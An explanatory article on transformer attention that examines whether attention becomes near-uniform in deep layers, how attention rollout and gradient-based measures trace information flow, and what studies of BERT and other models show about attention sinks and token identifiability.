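# Near-Uniform Attention in the Higher Layers of Transformers, and Tracing Information Flow with Attention Rollout

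## What attention weights are, and why they are hard to trace through many layers

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and almost all of today's large language models descend from it. Attention is the operation that passes the information. For each position, it computes a list of weights, one for every position in the text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a heat map that seems to show which words the model used.

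Attention weights are harder to interpret in deep models. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) reported that a small transformer had distinct attention patterns only in its first layers and nearly uniform ones above them. They proposed attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to trace a vector in a deep layer back to the input words.

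### From text to vectors

A transformer takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Google's language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018) has a list of 30,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learns during training. This vector has 512 numbers in the original transformer and 768 in the smaller version of BERT. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text.

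From then on, the model carries one vector per position, and each layer updates every vector. The vector at position 5 initially encodes only the fifth token and its position, but what it encodes later depends on those updates.

### Inside one layer

Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, the layer takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j* and divides it by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

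$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive. Dividing by the total over all *n* positions makes each row sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all the scores in a row are equal, every weight is 1/*n*, which is called uniform attention. The full table of weights is called the attention matrix, or raw attention. Its columns need not sum to 1, so one position can receive a large weight from every row.

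Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. They suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning.

Queries and keys set the weights, and the value vectors supply the content. The output at position *i* is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row *i* of the attention matrix. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and each works with vectors of 64 numbers. The layer concatenates the eight outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Every head therefore has its own attention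 matrix, and anyone who wants one matrix per layer has to combine them. Abnar and Zuidema take the average.

Three other parts act on the result. The residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so each position keeps its earlier content alongside what attention brings in. This matters for tracing because the attention matrix doesn't record it. A position can give itself a weight near zero and still carry its old vector forward. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each vector so that their mean and variance are fixed (*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, 2019). The feed-forward part passes each vector through two linear maps with a simple nonlinear step between them, and has its own residual connection and normalization.

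Normalization and the feed-forward network process each position separately, so they can strengthen, weaken or transform what a vector contains but cannot move information between positions. Only attention can do that, which is why tracing information with attention weights might work.

### Encoders, decoders and the CLS token

In an encoder, every position can attend to every other position, left or right. A left-to-right decoder applies a causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. The first position's weight on itself is therefore always 1.

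A decoder generates text one token at a time, so during training it must not have access to the token it is supposed to predict. BERT is an encoder, and next-word prediction would be trivial for it because it already has access to the next word. With several layers, information about a word can even reach that word's own position through its neighbours. Devlin and colleagues therefore selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. The original transformer had both an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation while also attending to the encoder's output.

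To classify a whole text, an encoder needs to reduce many vectors to one. BERT does this with the CLS token, an extra token at the front of every input. Only the CLS token's final-layer vector goes to the classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the CLS vector loses. But using only the CLS vector makes it easier to trace influence, because there is just one final-layer vector to explain.

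### Why a weight on position 5 is not a weight on word 5

Abnar and Zuidema trained their model to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In one of their examples, "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because the subject is "key", even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural.

As an example, a two-layer model receives a CLS token followed by these five words. The percentages below are invented, include the effect of the residual connection, and omit negligible weights. In the first layer, position 5, which holds "cabinets", gets 60 percent of its new content from "key" and 40 percent from itself. CLS takes in nothing from the other positions yet. In the second layer, CLS gets 90 percent of its new content from position 5 and 10 percent from itself.

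In the second layer, which feeds the classifier, CLS takes 90 percent of its information from position 5, the position of "cabinets". By then, position 5 also contains information from "key". Of the 90 points, 54 come from "key" and 36 from "cabinets", so "key" has the most influence even though its own position gets almost no weight in this layer. A reader looking only at the second layer's heat map would see the strong link from CLS to "cabinets" and conclude that the model had relied on the wrong noun.

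Attention weights connect individual tokens only in the first layer. From the second layer on, they connect vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and each further layer mixes these vectors again. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists several studies that overlooked this. Some drew lines between words to show attention between vectors in deep layers, and others added up the attention to one position over several layers, as if that position held the same information in each.

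Both sharp and uniform attention weights can mislead about which words contribute to the output. A sharp weight can fall on a vector that already blends the whole sentence, and uniform weights over several vectors can still favour one word if information from that word has already spread to most of them.

### Two reference measures of influence

Checking a trace requires some measure of influence that does not come from the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema used two.

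Blank-out replaces the input tokens, one at a time, with a symbol for an unknown word and records how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. If blanking "key" changes the probability of "singular" a lot and blanking "to" hardly changes it, "key" was the more influential token. The idea is older than transformers. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One example was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat but praised a performance.

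Deleting a token shortens the text and shifts every later token to a new position, so the score would mix the effect of removing the token with the effect of the shift. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for the common practice of substituting a neutral token. But substitution can produce an input unlike any the model saw in training. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the hypothetical example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Blanking the only word leaves a bare mask symbol, which never occurred in that training. The model's prediction for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, and every blank-out score includes that prediction. They propose also training the model on partly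 blanked texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

Gradient influence scores each token without changing the text. The score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the token's embedding, which measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved slightly. One backward pass covers all the tokens, while blank-out needs a separate run for each. However, the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the model close to the input. Using only the derivative's size also discards its sign, so the score doesn't show whether a token pushed towards the answer or against it.

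Both measures can miss a token's influence when another token has the same effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a simple example of a network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to keep the sum at 1, and both gradients are zero because the output is flat at that point. Both measures therefore assign each input zero importance, even though the output depends entirely on these two inputs. The same could happen with a review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "pathetic".

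Another problem is that blank-out and gradient influence, used in this way, measure a token's effect on the model's *output*, not how much of the token a deep vector contains. The vector may contain information that the classifier does not use. If the CLS vector in the example contained a lot of information from "cabinets" but the classifier had learned to discount it, a correct trace would give "cabinets" a high score and blank-out would give it a low one.

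The gradient can get around this, because one can also take it for an intermediate vector. Brunner and colleagues did so with the twelve-layer version of BERT. For each vector *e* at position *j* in layer *l*, they computed the share that belongs to input token *i*:

$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

On 408 texts with an average length of 58 tokens, a position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of its vector's sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7 percent, so a position's own token still stands out after the last layer. But even after the first layer, most of the vector's sensitivity is to other tokens. These figures have the weaknesses of all gradient measures, but they seem to be strong evidence that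 the mixing is substantial.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Rollout was introduced while researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention agreed only weakly with the ranking by gradient (a mean rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). They could also often find very different weights that gave the same prediction, such as weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" in one negative review. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero and found that their main model kept its decision for more than 80 percent of the test documents in each of four datasets.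 Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and without using the network that normally computes them. They instead trained whole networks to reach the same predictions with different attention, and succeeded in some cases. But when a simpler model used the resulting weights as a guide to film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.700, against 0.905 with ordinary attention weights. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the one faithful account of a decision or only a plausible one.

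None of the three papers tested a transformer, but two encountered the mixing problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word on its own, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that without prior mixing, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. Both teams suspected that the recurrent network had spread each word's information over many positions before attention was applied, which a transformer does in every layer.

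Brunner and colleagues added a proof that infinitely many attention rows in a transformer can give exactly the same head output. The output is a weighted sum of vectors that span at most as many dimensions as the head has, 64 in BERT, so a text more than slightly longer than that has more weights than independent directions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the wider question of whether attention is explanation as contested, and notes that most of the earlier tests used encoders that classify text. Abnar and Zuidema agreed that equating attention with explanation is wrong, and took on the smaller task of turning the weights between deep vectors into weights on input tokens, for use in visualization and debugging.

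## Checking how close attention is to uniform in each layer

The observation that attention becomes more uniform with depth comes from one small model, an encoder that Abnar and Zuidema trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. It had six layers, eight heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. They built it from GPT-2's transformer blocks, but left out the causal mask and added a CLS token. Its accuracy was 96 percent.

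The evidence is a few plots. One shows the attention weights between all positions for a single correctly classified sentence, and the positions have distinct patterns only in the first couple of layers. Others show the CLS token's weights for three sentences, and those weights are almost uniform above layer three. Abnar and Zuidema did not measure how uniform the weights were, or how often they were nearly uniform across the test set.

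The plots also show the average of the eight heads in each layer, and averaging can make selective heads look uniform. Suppose a text has eight tokens and each of the eight heads puts all its weight on a different one. Every head is then as selective as possible, but the average weight on each token is exactly 1/8.

Heads in real models differ a lot. In language models that process long texts, *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found some heads that always concentrate almost all their weight on one token and others whose spread changes from position to position. In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the attention of different layers in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Most pairs of layers differed by only about 0.05 when heads were averaged,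 but adjacent layers differed by around 0.2 when compared head by head. Part of that increase comes from the arbitrary numbering of heads, since pairing each head with its closest match brought most layers below 0.1. Still, a plot of averaged heads can't show whether the individual heads are close to uniform.

### Two measures of uniformity

Entropy measures how widely a row of the attention matrix spreads its weight. For weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

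$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of a token's attention weights is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, log *n*, when each of the *n* tokens gets 1/*n*. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. Dividing the entropy by log *n* gives it as a fraction of the maximum, which makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

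The total variation distance from uniform is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_j - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

The total variation distance from uniform is the share of a row's attention weight that would have to move to make the row uniform. Suppose one of eight tokens gets a weight of 0.65 and the other seven get 0.05 each. The distance is 0.525, so more than half the weight would have to move, yet the entropy is 1.92 bits out of a possible 3, or 64 percent of the maximum. Entropy can stay fairly high despite a single large weight when many small ones remain, so it helps to report both numbers.

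With a causal mask, the third position in a text can attend to only three tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 3 however long the text is. Averaging raw entropies over all positions would therefore make the early ones look focused merely because they can attend to few tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. However, it averages the heads before computing the entropy, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. Checking whether the heads themselves are close to uniform requires computing each head's entropy before averaging.

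### Flat rows and identical rows

Uniform attention makes every row of the matrix the same, but rows can also be the same without being flat. Both of these matrices have identical rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.33 & 0.33 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.90 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.90 & 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each position receives the plain average of the three value vectors in the matrix on the left, and mostly the first token's value vector in the matrix on the right. In both cases, attention adds the same content at every position, so it doesn't help distinguish them. But it would be badly wrong to say that all tokens contribute equally in the matrix on the right.

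People sometimes confuse uniform attention with attention concentrated on a single token because both give matrices of rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) measured rank in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and found that 22 of the last 24 layers had attention matrices of rank 1. This result is not strong support for the 2020 observation, because the matrices in many deep layers had nearly all their weight in a single column, often that of the first token, which is about as far from uniform as attention can get.

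Rank is especially misleading under a causal mask. If each position spreads its weight evenly over itself and the earlier tokens, the rows for a three-token sequence are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No row is a linear combination of the others, so the matrix has full rank even though every row is as uniform as the mask allows. A better check measures each row's distance from uniform and, separately, its distance from the average row.

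### How similar vectors flatten attention

Abnar and Zuidema suggested that attention flattens because vectors in higher layers have taken in so much context that they may all carry similar information. The argument depends on how the softmax treats similar inputs. Write each vector as a shared part *x* plus a deviation *r*, so that position *i* holds $x + r_i$. If the matrix *M* combines the query and key weights of a head, the score of position *j* for position *i* is

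$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x + r_i)^\top M (x + r_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = c_i + \frac{x^\top M r_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{r_i^\top M r_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $c_i$ collects everything that is the same for all *j*. The softmax depends only on differences between the scores in a row, so $c_i$ has no effect on the weights. As the vectors become alike, the deviations shrink, the two remaining terms approach zero, and every weight approaches 1/*n*.

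How similar the vectors must be for attention to be nearly uniform depends on the head. The ratio between two attention weights in the same row is the exponential of the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.1 makes one weight about 11 percent larger than the other, while a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as large. A head with large query and key weights can turn small differences between vectors into large differences in score, so it can still attend selectively when the vectors are almost the same by other measures.

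The formula also shows how rows can become identical without becoming uniform. The term $x^\top M r_j$ depends only on the position receiving attention, so it is the same in every row. Rows differ only through $r_i^\top M r_j$. Halving all the deviations halves the first term but quarters the second. As vectors grow alike, the rows therefore tend to become similar to each other before they become uniform, and a large shared part *x* can keep them peaked for longer.

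Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, state a theorem that attention weights become nearly uniform as the average cosine similarity between token vectors approaches 1. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, so the argument also needs them to have similar lengths, which layer normalization roughly ensures. The theorem doesn't show how close the vectors in real models come to this limit. As evidence, Liu and Liu cite studies in which higher layers change each token's vector less than lower layers do. Those studies compare a token's vector with its own vector one layer later, whereas the theorem concerns similarity between different tokens.

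They also state the converse, that attention stays non-uniform as long as the vectors remain diverse. This can't be true of every head. If a head's query weights are all zero, all its scores are zero and its attention is exactly uniform, however different the vectors are. So near-uniform attention doesn't show that the vectors are similar, even though similar vectors can produce it. Abnar and Zuidema inferred the similarity from the near-uniform attention weights and did not measure it.

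### Rank collapse and the role of the residual connection

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that attention on its own would make all the vectors the same. They considered a network of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward parts. If ρ measures how far the vectors are from being identical, then for a single head, each layer satisfies

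$$\rho_{l+1} \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}} \, \rho_l^{\,3}$$

where β is a bound on the size of the layer's weights. If the factor in front is 1 and ρ starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors ends up with rank 1. Repeated averaging would bring the vectors together in any case, but the collapse speeds up because similar vectors also make the attention rows more alike, which mixes the tokens faster.

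Real transformers have residual connections, which carry part of each token's original vector to the top layer without mixing it with other tokens' vectors. Dong and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The vectors in all three models quickly collapsed to nearly identical values when the residual connections were removed, but not when they were left in place. The test somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing the connections, because the feed-forward parts received inputs unlike any from training and the models had no chance to adapt. It gives no reason to expect full collapse in an ordinary trained transformer.

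Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, found that residual connections give less protection against tokens becoming alike when networks are very deep. They studied transformers with random initial weights. With ordinary residual connections, the similarity between tokens rose with depth and would reach 1 in an infinitely deep network. Scaling what each layer adds in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers prevented this.

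Their calculations assume that attention is exactly uniform. They prove that this holds at initialization in the limit of infinitely wide queries and keys, and their simulations with vectors of about 512 numbers came close to the predictions. The assumption concerns random weights and applies to the first layer as much as to the last, so these results are not evidence that trained models have uniform attention.

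The plots from 2020 may have another explanation. If attention starts out nearly flat in every layer, a layer that learns little will stay that way. Noci and colleagues show how this could happen. When all the value vectors are the same, changing the attention weights doesn't change the weighted average of the values, so the query and key weights get no gradient. An easy task could have a similar effect if the lower layers solve it alone, since training would then change the upper layers little. Predicting the number of a verb may be such a task. Comparing the trained model with its untrained version would help distinguish this explanation from the one about mixing, but Abnar and Zuidema do not report this comparison.

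### Measurements on larger trained models

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the 12-layer BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and computed the entropy of every head. The broadest heads were in the lower layers, especially the first, and typically gave at most 10 percent of their weight to any one word. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Abnar and Zuidema's model. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), which tested BERT on tasks outside language, also found the most focused heads mainly in layers 6 to 11, though it analysed only a few sequences.

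The CLS token in BERT's last layer is an exception. Its attention had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, which is 80 percent of the maximum for a 128-token passage. Clark and colleagues note that BERT's training uses this token's vector to judge whether one passage follows another, so it makes sense for the token to gather information from the whole input. The CLS token in Abnar and Zuidema's model also feeds a classifier, and its broad attention might have the same cause, which would make it a poor guide to attention at the other positions.

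Zhou, Fritz and Keuper (2024), in *MultiMax*, found that the vectors do grow more alike with depth in DeiT-small, an image transformer that treats each patch of an image as a token. This pattern held throughout training. They attribute it to the softmax, which always gives irrelevant patches some weight, so each layer mixes in a little of every patch. This reverses Abnar and Zuidema's explanation, in which similar vectors cause broad attention. Both effects could occur, and each would then strengthen the other.

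Zhou and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a function that can learn to suppress small weights. The model learned to suppress them from the third layer on, and more strongly in deeper layers. The vectors stayed more distinct, and accuracy on the ImageNet image collection rose from 80.4 to 81.0 percent. So the deep layers of this model seem to benefit from being selective, even if an ordinary softmax makes that difficult. But the experiment doesn't show how far each layer's attention is from uniform.

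Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the average entropy of attention rows in six left-to-right language models. Five of these use rotary embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries and keys according to their positions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* covers three smaller left-to-right models. The table lists their results beside those for BERT and the 2020 model.

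| Model | Attention by depth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer verb model | CLS almost uniform above layer 3, judged from plots | Abnar and Zuidema |
| BERT, 12 layers | Broadest heads in layer 1; CLS broad in the last layer | Clark and colleagues |
| OPT-1.3B | Entropy falls steadily, from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23 | *Attention Degradation* |
| LLaMA-1B | 0.91 nats in layer 3, 2.25 in layer 8, 1.02 in layer 14 | *Attention Degradation* |
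| GPT-2, 12 layers | Rises and falls, then ends broad at 2.32 nats | *Attention Degradation* |
| Five models with rotary embeddings | Falls from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, with sharp patterns at the end | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Bloom 1.7B, without rotary embeddings | Falls in the same way but rises again in the last layers | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |

Entropies in nats are easier to interpret as numbers of tokens. A row that spread its weight equally over 50 tokens would have an entropy of 3.91 nats, and 0.79 nats corresponds to about two tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues appear to use a scale from 0 to 1, so their values are not comparable with the others. The direction of change within each model is more informative than the differences between models.

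In most of these models, attention is more even in the early layers. Other recent work mostly agrees about the early layers but less about the final ones. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) also found LLaMA-1B's highest entropy in layer 1, at 2.787 nats, and low values in layers 13, 14 and 16. The heads in layer 1 differed widely, so an average would hide some focused heads even there. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that entropy fell with depth in a few selected decoder models, but warns that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

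*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measured three open models on 11 tasks. Entropy fell sharply in the first layers, rose and fell in the middle, then rose again before a final drop. In the ordinary transformer that *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) used as its baseline, entropy jumped near the end. Final layers with broad attention, like those of GPT-2 and Bloom, are therefore not rare. But most of these measurements do not fit the general rule, still given in the overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), that later layers spread attention more evenly.

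### Attention sinks

Attention in the middle layers is far from uniform partly because many heads put a large share of their weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes little. In BERT, the sink is usually the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were uniform, two separators in a 128-token input would together receive about 1.6 percent.

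A likely explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to pass on. One BERT head links the objects of verbs to their verbs, and picks the right verb 87 percent of the time. For words that are not nouns, it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues also found that from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators barely affected the model's predictions. They concluded that a head may use the separator as a way of doing nothing.

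In left-to-right models the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites work finding that the first token often received the most attention in 98 percent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. It also reports that sinks in image models tend to be background patches.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced these sinks to the size of the first token's vector, which in most of their models grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier length within the first few layers. When they removed what the first feed-forward part of LLaMA3 8B adds to that vector, the vector did not grow and the sinks disappeared. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their weight on average fell from between 85 and 100 percent to zero.

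According to the same work, the matrix of token vectors in the middle layers is close to rank 1, as in rank collapse, but only because the first token's vector is so large that it outweighs all the others. The other vectors need not be similar. A test of whether tokens have become alike should therefore leave out the first token or compare the other vectors in pairs.

Sinks are hard to remove but not inevitable. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving each head an artificial sink that takes up spare weight without representing any token. This worked in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and the developers left the feature out of the final model. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* had more success with gated attention, which lets a model reduce the output of attention directly. The gated model's sinks were much weaker than the baseline's.

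A sink can also hide flat attention among the remaining tokens. Suppose a text has 128 tokens and a head gives half its weight to the first one and spreads the rest evenly. The row's distance from uniform is 0.49, which is clearly not flat. But if one drops the first token and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the rest of the row is perfectly uniform. The full row is useful for seeing where the weight goes, and the rescaled row for seeing whether the head distinguishes between the words of the text, which is probably what a reader of a heat map wants to know.

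Uniform attention is a problem for tracing because the weights don't single out any token. Sinks cause almost the opposite problem, because they single out a token whose value vector is often close to zero. A head may put half its weight on the first token even though almost no information comes from it, and a method that uses only the weights will still attribute information to that token.

### Replacing or removing attention in deep layers

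If attention in the deep layers were already uniform, replacing it with exactly uniform weights should not hurt performance. Mu and colleagues tried this on LLaMA3-8B, changing two adjacent layers at a time and measuring the effect on three sets of questions. Changing the shallow layers ruined performance, but changing the deep layers often made little difference.

The harmless region began at a different depth for each task. To keep 90 percent of its performance on PIQA, a fairly easy test of everyday physical reasoning, the model needed accurate attention weights only in the shallow layers. It needed them in the first half of the network for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it needed them in most layers for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

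The experiment measures how much the original weights in deep layers affect the answer, so it doesn't show that they were uniform. Mu and colleagues suggest that the vectors carried by the residual connection become so large that a deep layer can hardly change them. In that case, deep attention could be sharply peaked and still have little effect on the answer. The same would be true of a head that attends mostly to a sink.

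Liu and Liu went further and removed the queries and keys from eight of the top layers of LLaMA3.1-8B. In those layers, each position receives only its own value vector, multiplied by a factor tuned for each layer. Scores fell from 49.7 to 36.2 percent on GSM8K and from 62.9 to 34.5 percent on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The fall was smaller on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, from 70.6 to 61.5 percent. Other pruning methods that removed the same share of heads, but not only from the top layers, scored below 3 percent on GSM8K. So attention seems to matter less in high layers than in lower ones, but the model still relies on it.

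The vectors in the top eight layers of LLaMA3.1-8B must still differ in ways that affect its answers, because removing the averaging lowered scores by 9 to 28 points on these three tests. If every position in a layer held the same vector, the value vectors would also be identical. Their average would then equal each position's own value, and removing the averaging would change nothing.

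## Testing whether a deep vector still identifies its input token

Abnar and Zuidema present rollout as a response to a "lack of token identifiability" in higher layers, for which they cite Brunner and colleagues. That paper's findings are more mixed. In BERT, other tokens account for most of the influence on a deep vector, yet a simple calculation can usually still recover the token the vector started from.

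Saying that a vector has lost its input token's identity can mean that the token accounts for only a small share of the vector, that a simple readout fails to recover it, or that the vector no longer contains the information at all. The first two can be true without the third, because a token with a small share can still be easy to recover, and a more complex readout may succeed where a simple one fails.

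### The identifiability test

The test takes a vector from some layer and tries to pick out its input token from all the tokens in the same text. Brunner and colleagues apply a map $g_l$ that turns the vector $e_i^l$ at position *i* in layer *l* into an estimate of the input embedding. They then look up the nearest real input embedding in the text:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_{k} \ \text{dist}\big(g_l(e_i^l),\, x_k\big)$$

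The token counts as identified if the lookup returns its own position, $\hat{\imath} = i$. The token identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens identified.

Nobody knows the best map in advance, so they learned it from pairs of deep vectors and input embeddings. They tried a linear map and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and compared both with an untrained lookup that uses the deep vector unchanged. They tried both Euclidean and cosine distance.

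The experiment used the 12-layer BERT and the same 408 texts as the gradient measurements, 21,723 tokens in total. Each of ten different splits used 70 percent of the data to train each map, 15 percent to decide when to stop training and 15 percent to test it. All tokens of a text stayed in the same part of a split, so no map trained on its test sentences. Random guessing would be right about 1.7 percent of the time.

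The test is easier than a search of BERT's full vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, because the lookup chooses from only about 58 candidates on average. Each input embedding also includes the token's position vector, so a deep vector that retained only its position could still pass. Earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, but tokens remain identifiable in much later layers, so Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the results. A lookup that used only the token embeddings would show more clearly whether deep vectors retain the token's identity.

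### Results for BERT

The untrained lookup worked well up to layer 4, and then its success rate fell roughly linearly with depth. That decline fits the phrase "lack of token identifiability", but a learned linear map with cosine distance still recovered 93 percent of tokens at the last layer. Most of the identity information was therefore still present, but in different directions than in the input. The neural network did about as well as the linear map, so a more flexible readout seems to add little. Cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance, which led Brunner and colleagues to conjecture that BERT encodes identity mainly in a vector's direction.

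They also trained a map on one layer and applied it to the others. The success rate of a map trained on layer 1 dropped quickly with depth, to below 70 percent at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94 percent of tokens there and did better on most earlier layers. This may be because the directions that carry the token's identity in the last layer already carry it in the first, while other directions that are useful at layer 1 later come to carry information about the context.

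The last layer differs somewhat from the rest. Maps trained on layer 11 did noticeably worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect this is because BERT is also trained to predict whether one passage follows another, a task that uses only the CLS token's final vector. They found some support in versions of BERT fine-tuned for classification, which also uses only that vector. In these models, matching last-layer vectors to those of the previous layer became much harder with Euclidean distance, while matching with cosine distance was affected much less.

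They also tried to recover tokens one, two or three positions away. This worked much less well than recovering the vector's own token, and the success rate fell with distance and depth. So a deep vector in BERT identifies its own token better than it identifies neighbouring tokens, even though those tokens influence it. The main results also held on two other datasets with shorter texts, averaging 11 and 39 tokens.

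BERT's training may make its last layer look better at preserving tokens than it is. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks: translation, predicting the next word, and predicting masked words as BERT does. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a vector and its input token, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. To make the estimate feasible, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces and sorted their vectors into 10,000 clusters.

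Information about the input token fell steadily with depth in the next-word model and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors retained the token throughout, because the top of a masked-word model has to produce the token that belongs at each position, which in ordinary text is the token already there.

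Voita and colleagues could separate the two by looking only at positions where they had replaced the token with a random one. Information about the random token decreased with depth, while information about the correct token increased. Some of the 93 percent at BERT's last layer may therefore come from predicting the token from its context. A model trained only to predict the number of a verb is not trained to reconstruct its input, so its tokens could be less identifiable than BERT's. Abnar and Zuidema did not run the identifiability test on their model.

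### Hidden Token Attribution

The lookup gives a yes or no for each token and doesn't measure how much of the vector comes from that token. Brunner and colleagues measured this with the gradient shares introduced earlier, a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. The median share of a position's own token fell from 30.6 percent after layer 1 to 14.4 percent at layer 6 and 10.7 percent after the last layer, so most of the decline happened in the first half of the network.

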